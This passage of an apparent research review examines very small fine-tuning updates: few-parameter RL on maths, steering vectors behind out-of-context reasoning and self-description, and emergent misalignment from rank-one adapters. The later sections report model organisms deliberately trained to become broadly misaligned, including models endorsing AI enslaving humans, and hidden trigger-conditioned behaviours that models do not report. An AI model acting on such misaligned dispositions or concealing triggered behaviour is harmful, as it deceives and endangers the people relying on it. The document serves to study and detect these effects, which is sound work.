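| Instruct, 100,352 parameters (Morris) | 92.8 | 78.0 | 37.1 | 43.3 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 54.6 |
| Base, full fine-tuning (Zeng) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 38.6 | 40.4 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

Morris and colleagues state that 196 parameters keep 87% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. That figure is (53.2 − 40.3) / (55.2 − 40.3), where 53.2 is the score of an Instruct model with the adapter, 40.3 is the base model's score before training, and 55.2 is the base model's score after full fine-tuning. Compared with the untrained Instruct model, training 13 parameters raises the average score by 1.7 points or lowers it by 1.3, depending on how the untrained model decodes. Training 196 parameters raises it by 1.8 to 4.8 points. These differences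 are rough because the two groups used different graders and length limits.

The label could instead be wrong, in which case the adapters started from the base model and the comparison is fair. The MATH-500 scores make this unlikely. Kulkarni and colleagues' RL runs with 16 parameters on the base model reached only 67.7% even with greedy decoding, well short of 74.6%.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives better evidence, since both groups list it as the same model. Full fine-tuning raised its average from 37.2 to 59.5. Training 196 parameters raised it to 43.7, or 29% of that gain, and training 392 raised it to 52.8, or 70%. A few hundred parameters can reproduce much of the gain from full RL on this model, but the evidence that 13 can do so is much weaker.

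### Larger models and other families

Within the Qwen2.5 Instruct family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their fully tuned performance. Morris and colleagues infer that models with trillions of parameters may be tunable for many tasks with only a handful of trained parameters.

But larger models also start closer to the ceiling. According to the technical report, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scores 95.9% on GSM8K before this fine-tuning, which is already more than 95% of the maximum possible score. A threshold based on the share of the *gain* would separate the effect of model size from that of a high starting score.

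Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters and reached 85% with 500. If this was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the 500 parameters may have added almost nothing, because that model scores 84.5% without them in the Qwen report.

Kulkarni and colleagues found an even sharper divide among base models. Training up to four parameters with RL changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B on GSM8K and MATH-500 by at most 1.9 points. Llama and Mistral had room to improve, since a rank-32 LoRA raised their greedy GSM8K scores by about 19 points.

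The difficulty of the training problems may explain part of this. These three models solved only 1–3% of the problems at the start, so in at least 90% of groups all four sampled solutions earned the same reward, which gave RL no training signal. Zeng and colleagues had warned that RL fails when the problems are too hard for the base model.

### Is this a fact about Qwen?

Even if the Qwen results are correct, they may be weak evidence about learning to reason. If Qwen saw similar problems in pretraining, a tiny update might only need to bring out solutions it had already learned. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility and cite work that attributes unreliable RL results to contaminated data.

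Qwen's developers filtered their training data by removing any text that shared a sequence of at least 13 tokens with a test item, in order but possibly with gaps, if that sequence covered at least 60% of the shorter text. This catches near-copies, but a reworded problem or a new one of the same type can pass. Contamination would also raise the model's score before fine-tuning, so it can't account for a gain by itself. But it could explain why such a small change to the model is enough to produce one.

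A related worry is that Qwen improves under almost any reward. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math models improved at mathematics even with random rewards, while the same treatment often failed on other model families. Vakada and colleagues found something similar. Their trained biases did as well with majority answers as with correct ones, but majority answers are often right, so this shows only that Qwen tolerates errors in the reward. Morris and colleagues report no run with random rewards, which would have been an easy and informative control for a 13-parameter adapter.

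RL on mathematics also works outside the Qwen family. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, it raised Llama 3.1 8B from 39.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K and Mistral-7B from 21.2% to 75.0%. Llama also began to check its work more often, while the 7B and 32B Qwen models already did so and changed little. But these runs trained every weight, so they are not evidence that a tiny update works outside Qwen.

Consistent with this pattern, Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Contamination and good pretraining would both make that easier, and the available experiments don't distinguish between their effects.

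### Do rewards carry cleaner information than demonstrations?

Morris and colleagues attribute the gap between RL and SFT to the information the model must absorb under each method. A demonstration contains the reasoning that matters along with wording, layout and other accidental choices. SFT doesn't distinguish between these, so it trains the model to fit all of them. In RL, the useful information is all in the reward, at most one bit per solution, as Thinking Machines Lab also argued. Features that affect correctness correlate with the reward, while the rest vary independently of it and average out over many samples. A small adapter should therefore be able to store what RL teaches but not what SFT teaches.

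The bit count can explain why 13 parameters are enough only if very little of the reward information is useful. Three passes over 7,500 problems, with four solutions each, give up to 90,000 bits of reward, but the adapter's 13 parameters hold only 208 bits at 16 bits each.

The comparison also changes two things at once. RL trained on the model's own solutions, while SFT used answers from the dataset. Yet the argument as Morris and colleagues set it out assumes SFT on the model's own *correct* solutions. With a reward of 1 or 0, the two methods are then closely related. If p is the chance of solving problem x, the basic RL gradient is

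E[R(y) ∇log π(y|x)] = p · E[∇log π(y|x) | y is correct]

The right side is the SFT gradient on the model's own correct solutions, weighted by how often the model succeeds. Subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does, reduces noise without changing the gradient's average direction. So if SFT used fresh correct solutions from the model at every step, it probably would not need a much larger adapter.

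The source of the text could therefore explain much of the gap. To imitate someone else's solutions, the model has to change its style, which it doesn't have to do when training on its own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on model outputs might behave differently, but they don't test it. Their low baseline is another problem, because both SFT scores are below what the untrained model achieves elsewhere. RL did better in this set-up, but the results don't establish a general difference in capacity.

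### Searching for the numbers without gradients

When there are only a few numbers to choose, methods other than gradient descent become practical. Kulkarni and colleagues instead used Bayesian optimisation, which finds good settings when each trial takes a lot of compute and gives a noisy result. They used the same coefficients for every weight matrix but drew separate random matrices for each.

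Each trial loads a candidate setting into the model and counts how many of 256 random training problems the model solves. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score and its uncertainty at untried settings, then uses all results so far to propose the next candidate. The search stays near the best setting found and widens or narrows its range depending on whether new trials help. Kulkarni and colleagues limited the search to about the distance GRPO could have moved each coefficient, and gave both methods the same random slice to search.

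The table shows gains in percentage points on MATH-500, with sampled solutions.

| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B base, GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B base, search | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 8.5 | 12.0 |

The search used about 30% of GRPO's training compute. On Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, the two methods performed about equally, mostly because neither improved the models much. With eight trained parameters, the search no longer had an advantage on the Qwen2.5-7B base model, and with 64 or 256 it was unreliable.

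This search is a better test of whether a few bits of reward are enough. A count from 0 to 256 carries about 8 bits, so roughly 500 trials supply at most about 4,000 bits, compared with up to about 100,000 in a typical GRPO run here. The search had no information about which solutions were correct, yet it found settings at least as good as GRPO's. For these very small adapters on Qwen, a few thousand bits are enough to get the available gains.

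There was almost no gain to find on the Instruct model. The settings chosen by the search improved the training score by an estimated 0.8 to 2.3 points, but accuracy on MATH-500 stayed the same or fell by up to a point. Picking the best of several hundred noisy trials tends to favour those that scored well by luck. GRPO did less harm because it starts from the unmodified model and drifts only slightly when the rewards give no consistent direction.

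Many of the gains on the base model came from making sampling more reliable. Training 256 parameters with GRPO raised the model's sampled accuracy from 64.9% to 80.5% on GSM8K and from 43.5% to 60.4% on MATH-500. The untrained model scores higher than this with greedy decoding, at 88.0% on GSM8K and 64.0% on MATH-500. A rank-32 LoRA with 81 million parameters beat the greedy baseline on MATH-500, reaching 72.0%.

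Under greedy decoding, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often got stuck repeating itself at the end of its GSM8K answers. When Kulkarni and colleagues optimised greedy accuracy directly, two coefficients raised its score by 27.3 points, partly by stopping this repetition.

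## Out-of-context reasoning from one added vector

The mathematics experiments used the same kind of problem for training and testing. More surprisingly, a small update from training on one kind of question can also let a model answer a quite different kind.

Evans (*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, 2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires real reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the context window, the text the model is working from. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2024) studied an inductive form. They fine-tuned models on many short documents, each containing only indirect evidence of a hidden fact, and then asked questions that depended on the fact.

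In one task, the hidden fact is the identity of "City 50337", and the model is trained on the distances between it and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The training data never includes the city's real name, but after training on five such cities, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time. In another task, a codename stands for a Python function such as x + 14. The model is trained on one input and output at a time and must later write the function's definition. GPT-3.5 did worse when it was given up to 200 of the same documents in its prompt instead of being trained on them, which suggests it inferred the hidden facts during training.

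A third task, from *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025), concerns the model's own behaviour. Each training question offers a safe option and a risky one, such as a meme certain to get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 or none. One version of the model is trained to always choose the risky option and another to always choose the safe one, and both answer with a single letter. The version trained on risky choices then describes itself as risk-seeking, although no training example mentions its attitude to risk.

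### Training a single layer

Engels, Nanda and Rajamanoharan (2025), in their *Interim Research Report*, examined the internals of a Gemma 3 12B model trained on the risky-choice task. With rank-4 adapters on all layers, the model chose as intended on about 97% of new questions. An adapter on any single layer from about 18 to 28 also worked, though it generalized slightly less well to questions about the model itself.

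Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, extended this work to all three tasks, using rank-64 adapters. They compared adapters on all three MLP matrices of every layer with an adapter on one layer's MLP output projection. The best single-layer adapter matched or beat the full set, at least approximately. The best layer was 22 for risky choices, 2 for the function 3x + 2, and 15 for a city codename that stood for Tokyo.

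On the function and city tasks, the full set of adapters barely generalised. Wang and colleagues suspect that the single-layer adapter did better because it avoided overfitting. They conclude that many published cases of out-of-context reasoning work by adding a steering vector, but the usual kind of fine-tune didn't reproduce the effect on these two tasks in Gemma. They found the mechanism in a restricted adapter at a layer chosen for its good results, so GPT-3.5 may have solved the tasks differently.

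Wang and colleagues also made the tasks easier by using one codename per model, whereas Treutlein and colleagues taught five cities or 19 functions at once. With several codenames, one constant vector would have to make the first mean Paris and the second mean Tokyo, which is much harder.

### How 64 directions can become one

To see what the single-layer adapters had learned, Wang and colleagues gave the models a training example and an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. They recorded the vector that the adapter added to the MLP's output at each of the last 20 tokens of each text. The cosine similarities between the 780 pairs of these 40 vectors almost always had an absolute value close to 1.

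A rank of 64 only sets the maximum number of directions. For an MLP vector z, the adapter adds

BAz = (a₁·z)b₁ + … + (a₆₄·z)b₆₄

where the b's are the columns of B and the a's are the rows of A. If every column is a multiple of one vector, so that bᵢ = cᵢb, this becomes

BAz = [c₁(a₁·z) + … + c₆₄(a₆₄·z)] b

The number in brackets is a gain, so the adapter is effectively rank-one. Training can easily produce this result. B starts at zero, and each step of plain gradient descent adds to every column of B a combination of the loss gradients at the adapter's output. If those gradients mostly lie along one line, the columns will too.

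The risky-choice task is a good candidate for such gradients. A push towards the riskier option helps on every question. A constant preference for A or B doesn't help, because the risky option is sometimes A and sometimes B.

It's also possible that the columns point in many directions but the inputs z hardly vary, in which case even a full-rank update produces a nearly constant shift. Both explanations fit the cosine similarities. Computing the singular values of BA could help tell them apart, since one dominant singular value would mean that the columns had lined up.

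The distinction matters because shifts can have an absolute cosine similarity of 1 and still differ in gain. For example, shifts of 3b, 0.1b and −2b all have absolute similarities of 1 with one another. If half of an adapter's gains were 1 and the other half −1, every absolute similarity would still be 1, but the average shift would be zero, and so would the constant's share as defined by the earlier formula.

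For the risky-choice task, the interim report gives signed cosine similarities. In the model trained to choose safely, the shifts on about 90 tokens of a passage about poetry had similarities close to +1, except at the first token, so the gain had the same sign nearly everywhere. Its size probably varied somewhat, and Wang and colleagues left out early tokens because the shifts there sometimes spiked. But as long as the gain's standard deviation is smaller than its mean, a constant shift accounts for more than half of the mean squared shift. The shift for risky choices is therefore probably mostly constant. For the city and the function, the published similarities show only that the shifts lie along the same line.

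The vectors were recorded before Gemma 3 normalises the MLP's output, so even a perfectly constant shift would vary somewhat by the time it reached the residual stream.

### Extracting and training a fixed vector

If the adapter acts like a steering vector, a fixed vector taken from it should reproduce its effect. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of extracting one. One method took the leading principal component of 20 recorded shifts, the line along which they vary most. The other scaled each shift to length 1 and averaged the results, so that a token with a very large shift counted no more than any other. In both cases, they set the vector's strength to the adapter's average shift along the extracted direction.

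On the function 3x + 2, the extracted vectors matched the adapter at some early layers, but overall they generalised less well and gave more variable results. Part of the effect therefore remains when the gain is fixed. The worse performance may come from fixing the gain or from the strength chosen, since an average over 20 tokens may not be the best value for every question.

Wang and colleagues then trained vectors from scratch, without an adapter, and these matched or outperformed the adapters on all three tasks. But during training, they added the vector only at the last token before the answer for risky choices, and only at the codename's tokens for cities and functions. This is like using a rank-one adapter with its gain set by hand to 1 at those tokens and 0 elsewhere.

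This restriction probably helps. A question about the distance from City 12345 to Sydney involves two cities, and a vector that made every token more like "Tokyo" would also interfere with Sydney. The adapters had no such restriction and added vectors along their usual line even to the passage about Nelson, though the similarities don't show how large those vectors were. So for cities and functions, the success of trained vectors shows that one direction at the right tokens is enough, but not that the adapter's shift was constant.

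A trained vector does not always match the one obtained from an adapter. In the interim report, a trained safety vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the vector averaged from the adapter at the same layer, though it scored higher than that adapter on new choices.

### Did training find an existing concept?

In what they call a fuzzy hypothesis, Wang and colleagues propose that the base model already represents the relevant concept, such as Tokyo or caution, and that many of its circuits use that representation. They suggest that training pushes activations towards this representation because doing so helps the model answer the training questions. This would also affect the other circuits that use it, including those involved in naming the city or recalling its food.

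Because the weights are frozen, a trained vector can only work through circuits the model already has. It is uncertain whether the vector matches the model's own representation of the concept or triggers the right circuits in some other way.

In the safe version of the risky-choice task, the logit lens supports a match. The ten tokens closest to the adapter's layer-22 vector included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and Chinese and Russian words for reduction or lowering, as well as "clarinet". Their cosine similarities were only 0.07 to 0.08. The closest token to a random vector would score roughly 0.07 in Gemma 3 12B, which has a width of 3,840 and a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. But the closest tokens to a random vector wouldn't share a theme. Across layers 20 to 29, the proportion of relevant tokens, which Wang and colleagues judged by hand, also fell roughly where the adapters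 became less effective.

Trained vectors were harder to interpret. Of the ten tokens closest to the trained safety vector in the interim report, only a Chinese word for "reduce" was obviously related to caution. The least similar tokens were a little clearer, and included "intoxicating" and "zest".

The lens revealed nothing about the city and function vectors. The tokens closest to the Tokyo vector included "teger", "URI" and "engender", and the highest score was 0.072, about chance level. These vectors act at layers 15 and 2, where the lens is less reliable than near the output. A vector at a codename token may also work mainly by passing information to later tokens through attention, in which case it need not resemble any output word.

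In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found a case of this kind in vectors that control refusal. The vectors acted mainly through the value and output matrices of attention, and freezing all attention scores reduced performance by only 8.83%. When they decomposed the vectors' effect through these matrices, they found readable concepts even where the vector itself was unreadable. The unreadable Tokyo vector is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis, but it leaves the hypothesis without direct support on two of the three tasks. The learned city and function vectors also barely resembled vectors computed from the real concept.

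Other studies have tested whether generalisation depends on representations formed before fine-tuning. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the city and function fine-tunes on models saved at different points in pretraining. The ability to identify the city or function appeared and vanished suddenly, while scores on common benchmarks stayed stable. The researchers conjecture that the underlying representations break and recover, but they didn't measure them.

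Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, intervened on the representations directly. They pretrained 278 small transformers on geometric questions about cities, varying only the random seed. All the models ended with similar losses, but after fine-tuning on a new task, their accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. Copying a good model's internal representation into two poor models raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%, while copying only its predictions left them near 7%.

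This is good causal evidence that an existing representation can determine how fine-tuning generalises, at least in a toy world. The poor models still learned the fine-tuning task, but by reshaping their representations. Gemma's full set of adapters may have failed on cities and functions for a similar reason, since it could change much more than a single vector.

Whether fine-tuning uses a model's existing representation depends on the training task as well as on the model. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), Park added 100 invented cities to a small model pretrained on seven geometric tasks. Fine-tuning on angles involving the new cities let the model use them in the other tasks too. Fine-tuning on distances didn't, although the model already had a map that the new cities would have fit into.

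### Self-description from one rank-one adapter

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reduced the adapter further, to rank one on a single layer's MLP output projection. They used three tasks from Betley and colleagues: risky choices with Gemma 2 9B, insecure code with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and a word game with Gemma 2 27B. In the game, the model tries to make the other player say a secret word ("ring" or "spring") without saying it first. They tested each model with questions about itself, such as whether it writes secure code or which word it wants the user to say.

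The table gives the share of answers classified as self-aware.

| Intervention | Risky choices | Insecure code | Game, "ring" | Game, "spring" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank-32 adapters on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-one adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Principal component of the shifts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Trained steering vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

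A single rank-one adapter matches the full set on the first two tasks and scores 6 and 12 points lower on the game. As in Wang and colleagues' study, the single-layer scores come from the best layer for each task. The comparison has no scores for the untrained models, so it is hard to tell how much of each score comes from training.

The principal-component row is the most informative about gain. For a rank-one adapter, the leading component of the shifts should be the output vector b, up to sign. Steering with it replaces the variable gain with a constant, which Ward and colleagues' study of reasoning adapters did not test. Here, that replacement reduces performance by at most 9 points.

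In a separate comparison using the Qwen model for both risky choices and insecure code, the output vectors b for the two tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.02. But the b for risky choices had a similarity of −0.27 with the principal component for insecure code. The two similarities would have the same magnitude if that component were the insecure-code b or −b, so it may have come from another layer or another adapter.

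Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that self-awareness has a separate representation in each domain. They describe the similarities between the two tasks' vectors as near zero, but the values range from −0.27 to 0.19, and the similarity between two random vectors of Qwen's width would rarely fall outside ±0.05. Removing one task's direction from the other's vectors barely affected the scores, as expected, because removing a direction with a similarity of −0.27 shortens a vector by less than 4%. The better evidence for their conclusion is that vectors for one task scored only 0.10 to 0.22 on the other.

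Weak transfer also has a simpler explanation, which doesn't require the model to observe its own behaviour. A vector that strengthens the concept of risk would lead the model to choose risky options and to answer "risk" when a question offers "risk" or "safety", but there is no reason to expect it to make the model call its code insecure.

The interim report contains some evidence for this view. Removing "you" from the questions about the model's attitude to risk changed the results little, and steering affected choices and self-descriptions at roughly the same layers. Engels and colleagues suggest there may be no separate awareness mechanism. A commenter objected that "which is better, safety or risk?" is hardly different from "which do you prefer?", so the test could have missed such a mechanism. Lindsey (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) instead interprets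 Wang and colleagues' result as a sign that self-awareness is partly introspective. Asking the steered model about someone else's attitude to risk would help decide between these explanations. If it described a stranger as risk-seeking too, introspection would not be needed to explain how it describes itself.

Self-description is also less reliable when the behaviour is conditional. Wang and colleagues' models learned to take risks only after a trigger, but did not report this behaviour. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) got models to describe seven hidden behaviours, most tied to triggers, by training an extra rank-64 adapter for each model. Part of that training pulled the model's activations towards a contrastive vector for the behaviour. On the one dataset where they tried steering instead, adding directions while the model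 ran did not produce the same reports.

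## Emergent misalignment from rank-one adapters

In emergent misalignment, training on narrowly harmful data makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is a broader change than when a model that learns to choose risky options also describes itself as a risk-taker, since those two behaviors are related. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to answer 6,000 coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then praised Nazi ideology and said that AIs should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions 20% of the time, up from 0% before training. Training on the same code had no similar effect when the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching.

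The usual test has eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so gibberish doesn't count.

### One adapter on one layer

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces emergent misalignment. A model organism here is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. They report that these datasets produced misalignment rates of up to 40%, and that the effect appeared in chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

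The smallest model organism has one rank-one adapter, on the MLP output projection of layer 24 in the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The adapter has 5,120 + 13,824 = 18,944 parameters, about 0.0001% of the model. It can only add (a·z)b to the residual stream, where the direction b is fixed and the scalar a·z varies with the projection's input z.

A constant gain may not work quite as well. In *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, single-layer LoRAs made Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct misaligned, but steering vectors extracted from them reproduced only part of the effect. As with the function task in Wang and colleagues' experiments, part of the shortfall may come from how the vectors were extracted, because constant vectors trained directly also produce emergent misalignment.

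### A sudden turn during training

Turner and colleagues also found that a rank-one adapter learns its misalignment direction within a narrow window of training steps. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe how to measure such a turn. If v is one of the adapter's vectors, they compute

cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

at each step t. The result is −1 if v moves in a straight line and +1 if it doubles back.

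Rao and colleagues trained a rank-one adapter on risky financial advice, again with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model became misaligned and the adapter turned at about step 200, but they found no link between the turn and the rise in misalignment. This is weak evidence against a link because, by their description, the turn comes from the single-adapter run and the misalignment rates from a run with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. A delay between the two also wouldn't rule out a link. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Arnold and Lörch had found that behaviour changes well after the gradient norm peaks.

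The turn may have more to do with the form of the adapter than with misalignment. For loss gradients g at the output, the gradients of an adapter's two vectors are

for b: Σ (a·z)g  and for a: Σ (b·g)z

Since b starts at zero, a receives no gradient at first and begins to learn only as b grows. A steering vector has no second component, and Soligo, Turner and colleagues saw no sudden transition when they trained one. They attribute the difference to the adapter's several components learning together.

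### Adding and removing a misalignment direction

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, starts from a much larger fine-tune. They used bad medical advice to train rank-32 adapters on all seven matrices of all 48 layers, 336 adapters in total. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. They then computed a contrastive vector for each layer from the model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers.

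Adding one of these vectors to the original chat model caused misalignment at layers 12 to 31, with rates of up to 50% in the middle layers. Vectors computed only from answers on a particular subject caused more specific misalignment. For example, with a vector built from answers about gender, every misaligned answer was sexist. But these vectors had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general vector, so they may just combine general misalignment with a topic.

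To remove a direction, the researchers projected it out of the residual stream:

h → h − (v̂·h)v̂

where v̂ is the vector scaled to length 1. This is not the reverse of adding a steering vector. The amount removed depends on the token, so the operation has the same form as a rank-one adapter with input vector v̂ and output vector −v̂.

The removal tests used new vectors from a smaller medical organism with nine rank-one adapters. Removing each layer's own vector reduced misalignment from 11.25% to 0%, and using a single vector instead reduced it to 1%. A single vector from this organism also reduced misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5% in a 336-adapter model trained on extreme sports. So a direction found in one fine-tune can suppress most of the misalignment in another with different data and far more adapters.

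### The adapter writes in a different direction

The single adapter's output vector b has a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the contrastive vector at the same layer. Two random vectors of this width typically have a similarity of about 0.014 in absolute value, so the overlap may be more than chance, but it accounts for 0.16% of b's squared length.

Soligo and colleagues tested whether this small overlap matters. Removing the contrastive direction from b reduced misalignment by 30%, a large effect for such a small change to the vector. Removing the same direction from the whole residual stream reduced misalignment by 76% when done at layer 24 and by 98% when done at all layers.

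They conclude that b contains part of a shared misalignment direction along with much else. The comparison also shows that removal does more than undo the adapter. Once b has no component along v̂, whatever remains along v̂ at the end of layer 24 comes from the original model, so the difference between 30% and 76% must come from removing the original model's own activity along v̂. That activity could reflect the text the model has just written, since the original model also represents that text and the contrastive vector comes from averages over misaligned and aligned answers. Successful removal in another fine-tune is therefore good evidence that misaligned behaviour depends on v̂, but weaker evidence that the fine-tune itself added a component along v̂.

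Steering with b and steering with the contrastive vector have partly similar effects, even though the two vectors point in different directions. The changes they cause in activations become more similar in later layers, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.42, significantly higher than with random vectors.

### Medical and general misalignment in nine adapters

Soligo and colleagues used the nine-adapter organism to test whether the model had learned anything specific to medicine during fine-tuning. They sorted answers into four groups by whether each was aligned or misaligned, and whether it was medical or non-medical. To get medical answers to the general test questions, they added context such as "I am a doctor". They then trained logistic regressions to distinguish pairs of groups using only the nine gains.

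All the classifiers were over 60% accurate, and the best, which separated aligned from misaligned medical answers, reached 69%. To find out which gains mattered, the researchers retrained the classifiers on tokens that strongly influenced the difference between the fine-tuned and original models. Two adapters accounted for nearly all of the separation between medical and non-medical misalignment. Six others had large coefficients for separating aligned from misaligned answers on non-medical subjects.

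These coefficients may reflect the topic of the text rather than what the adapters do, as with the gains in Ward and colleagues' study. Soligo and colleagues therefore steered the model with subsets of the adapters. They concluded that the output vectors also separate the two kinds of misalignment, with two adapters producing the medical kind and six the general kind. If so, the fine-tune learned both a narrow solution and a general one, and a single direction doesn't fully describe the fine-tune.

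### Why the general solution is easier to learn

The model becomes harmful in general, which is odd because giving bad advice only about medicine would satisfy the training data just as well. In *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues forced a model to learn only the narrow behaviour and compared the results.

Diluting the data didn't confine the misalignment to medical advice. When bad medical advice was mixed with good advice on other subjects, general misalignment still appeared with only a sixth of the data bad. Eliminating it required diluting the bad advice 1:12, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

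What did work was a penalty on changes outside medicine:

loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ · KL on other subjects

KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, a model could seem equally narrow but become generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained parameters.

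The researchers trained narrow and general versions of a steering vector, a rank-one adapter and a rank-32 adapter, all at layer 24. The narrow steering vector is the most surprising because it adds the same shift whether or not the question is about medicine, so the later layers must produce the difference in behaviour. A narrow behaviour therefore doesn't require a gain that detects the topic.

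In all three cases, the general solution reached a lower loss on the medical training data, usually with a smaller update. This comparison favours the general solution somewhat, because the narrow one also had to satisfy the penalty. The researchers next tested stability by mixing in noise:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where x is the trained vector or matrix, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount. At every noise level they tried, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.

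In the most convincing test, the penalty was removed and training continued. Both the steering vector and the LoRA adapters reverted to the general solution. Some movement was to be expected without the penalty, but it could have been towards a better narrow solution.

In the discussion below the article, one of the researchers suggests that an imperfect test for "is this medical?" could explain the higher loss. Suppose a narrow model gives the next token of bad advice a probability of 0.9 in 95% of cases, but only 0.01 when the test fails. Its average loss is

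0.95 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 4.605 = 0.33

A general model that always gives the token a probability of 0.75 has a lower loss (0.29), even though its average probability is lower. A commenter objected that language models can easily recognise medical questions, so the test should rarely fail. The explanation also needs adjusting for steering vectors, which contain no such test.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules to look for an alternative solution. None gave better general alignment with a similar or lower training loss. This supports the idea that the general solution is easier to reach, though the search covered only one model and one dataset.

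For some data, a larger update can make it easier for a model to learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code. Misalignment was 10.4% with rank-one adapters, 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64 and about 0.1% with full fine-tuning. Each rank had only one training run, and the higher-rank adapters also learned the task further, so rank may not be the only cause. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still produced 22% misalignment.

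### Does one direction work for every dataset?

Soligo and colleagues compared only organisms trained on harmful advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) also used code as training data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the contrastive vectors for medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Format accounts for part of this difference. In a Qwen model, rewriting the medical advice as code lowered its vector's similarity to the original medical vector to 0.46.

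Removing a direction gave equally mixed results. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from two models trained on bad medical advice. The Olmo results are from Li, Dai and colleagues, and the Qwen results are from Drake and Eberstadt.

| Model | Direction removed | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | its own | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | from insecure code | 4.5 | 15.3 |
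| Qwen2.5-32B | its own | 21.4 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | random | 21.4 | about 22 |

The rise to 15.3% is hard to interpret without a comparison run that removes a random direction from Olmo. In Qwen, removing the insecure-code direction didn't reduce misalignment either.

Even the similarity between vectors from different advice datasets may be partly an artefact. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and unrelated contrastive vectors can look similar because they share those directions. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. The similarity between the financial and sports vectors then fell from 0.57 to 0.04, and the highest between any two datasets was 0.27, for code and medical advice. Repeated runs on the same code data had similarities of 0.75–0.84. Drake and Eberstadt describe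 a partly shared subspace rather than one axis.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found much closer agreement between the three published advice organisms. After subtracting a common component, Nadaf measured a similarity of 0.90 between the activation shifts they cause, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. This correction differs from whitening, and the comparison didn't include an organism trained on code.

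The organisms also appear to share components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, again all trained on advice, and ranked the attention heads in each by how far they pushed activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. Replacing the outputs of the top five heads with those of the original model reduced misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5% for financial advice, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% for medical advice.

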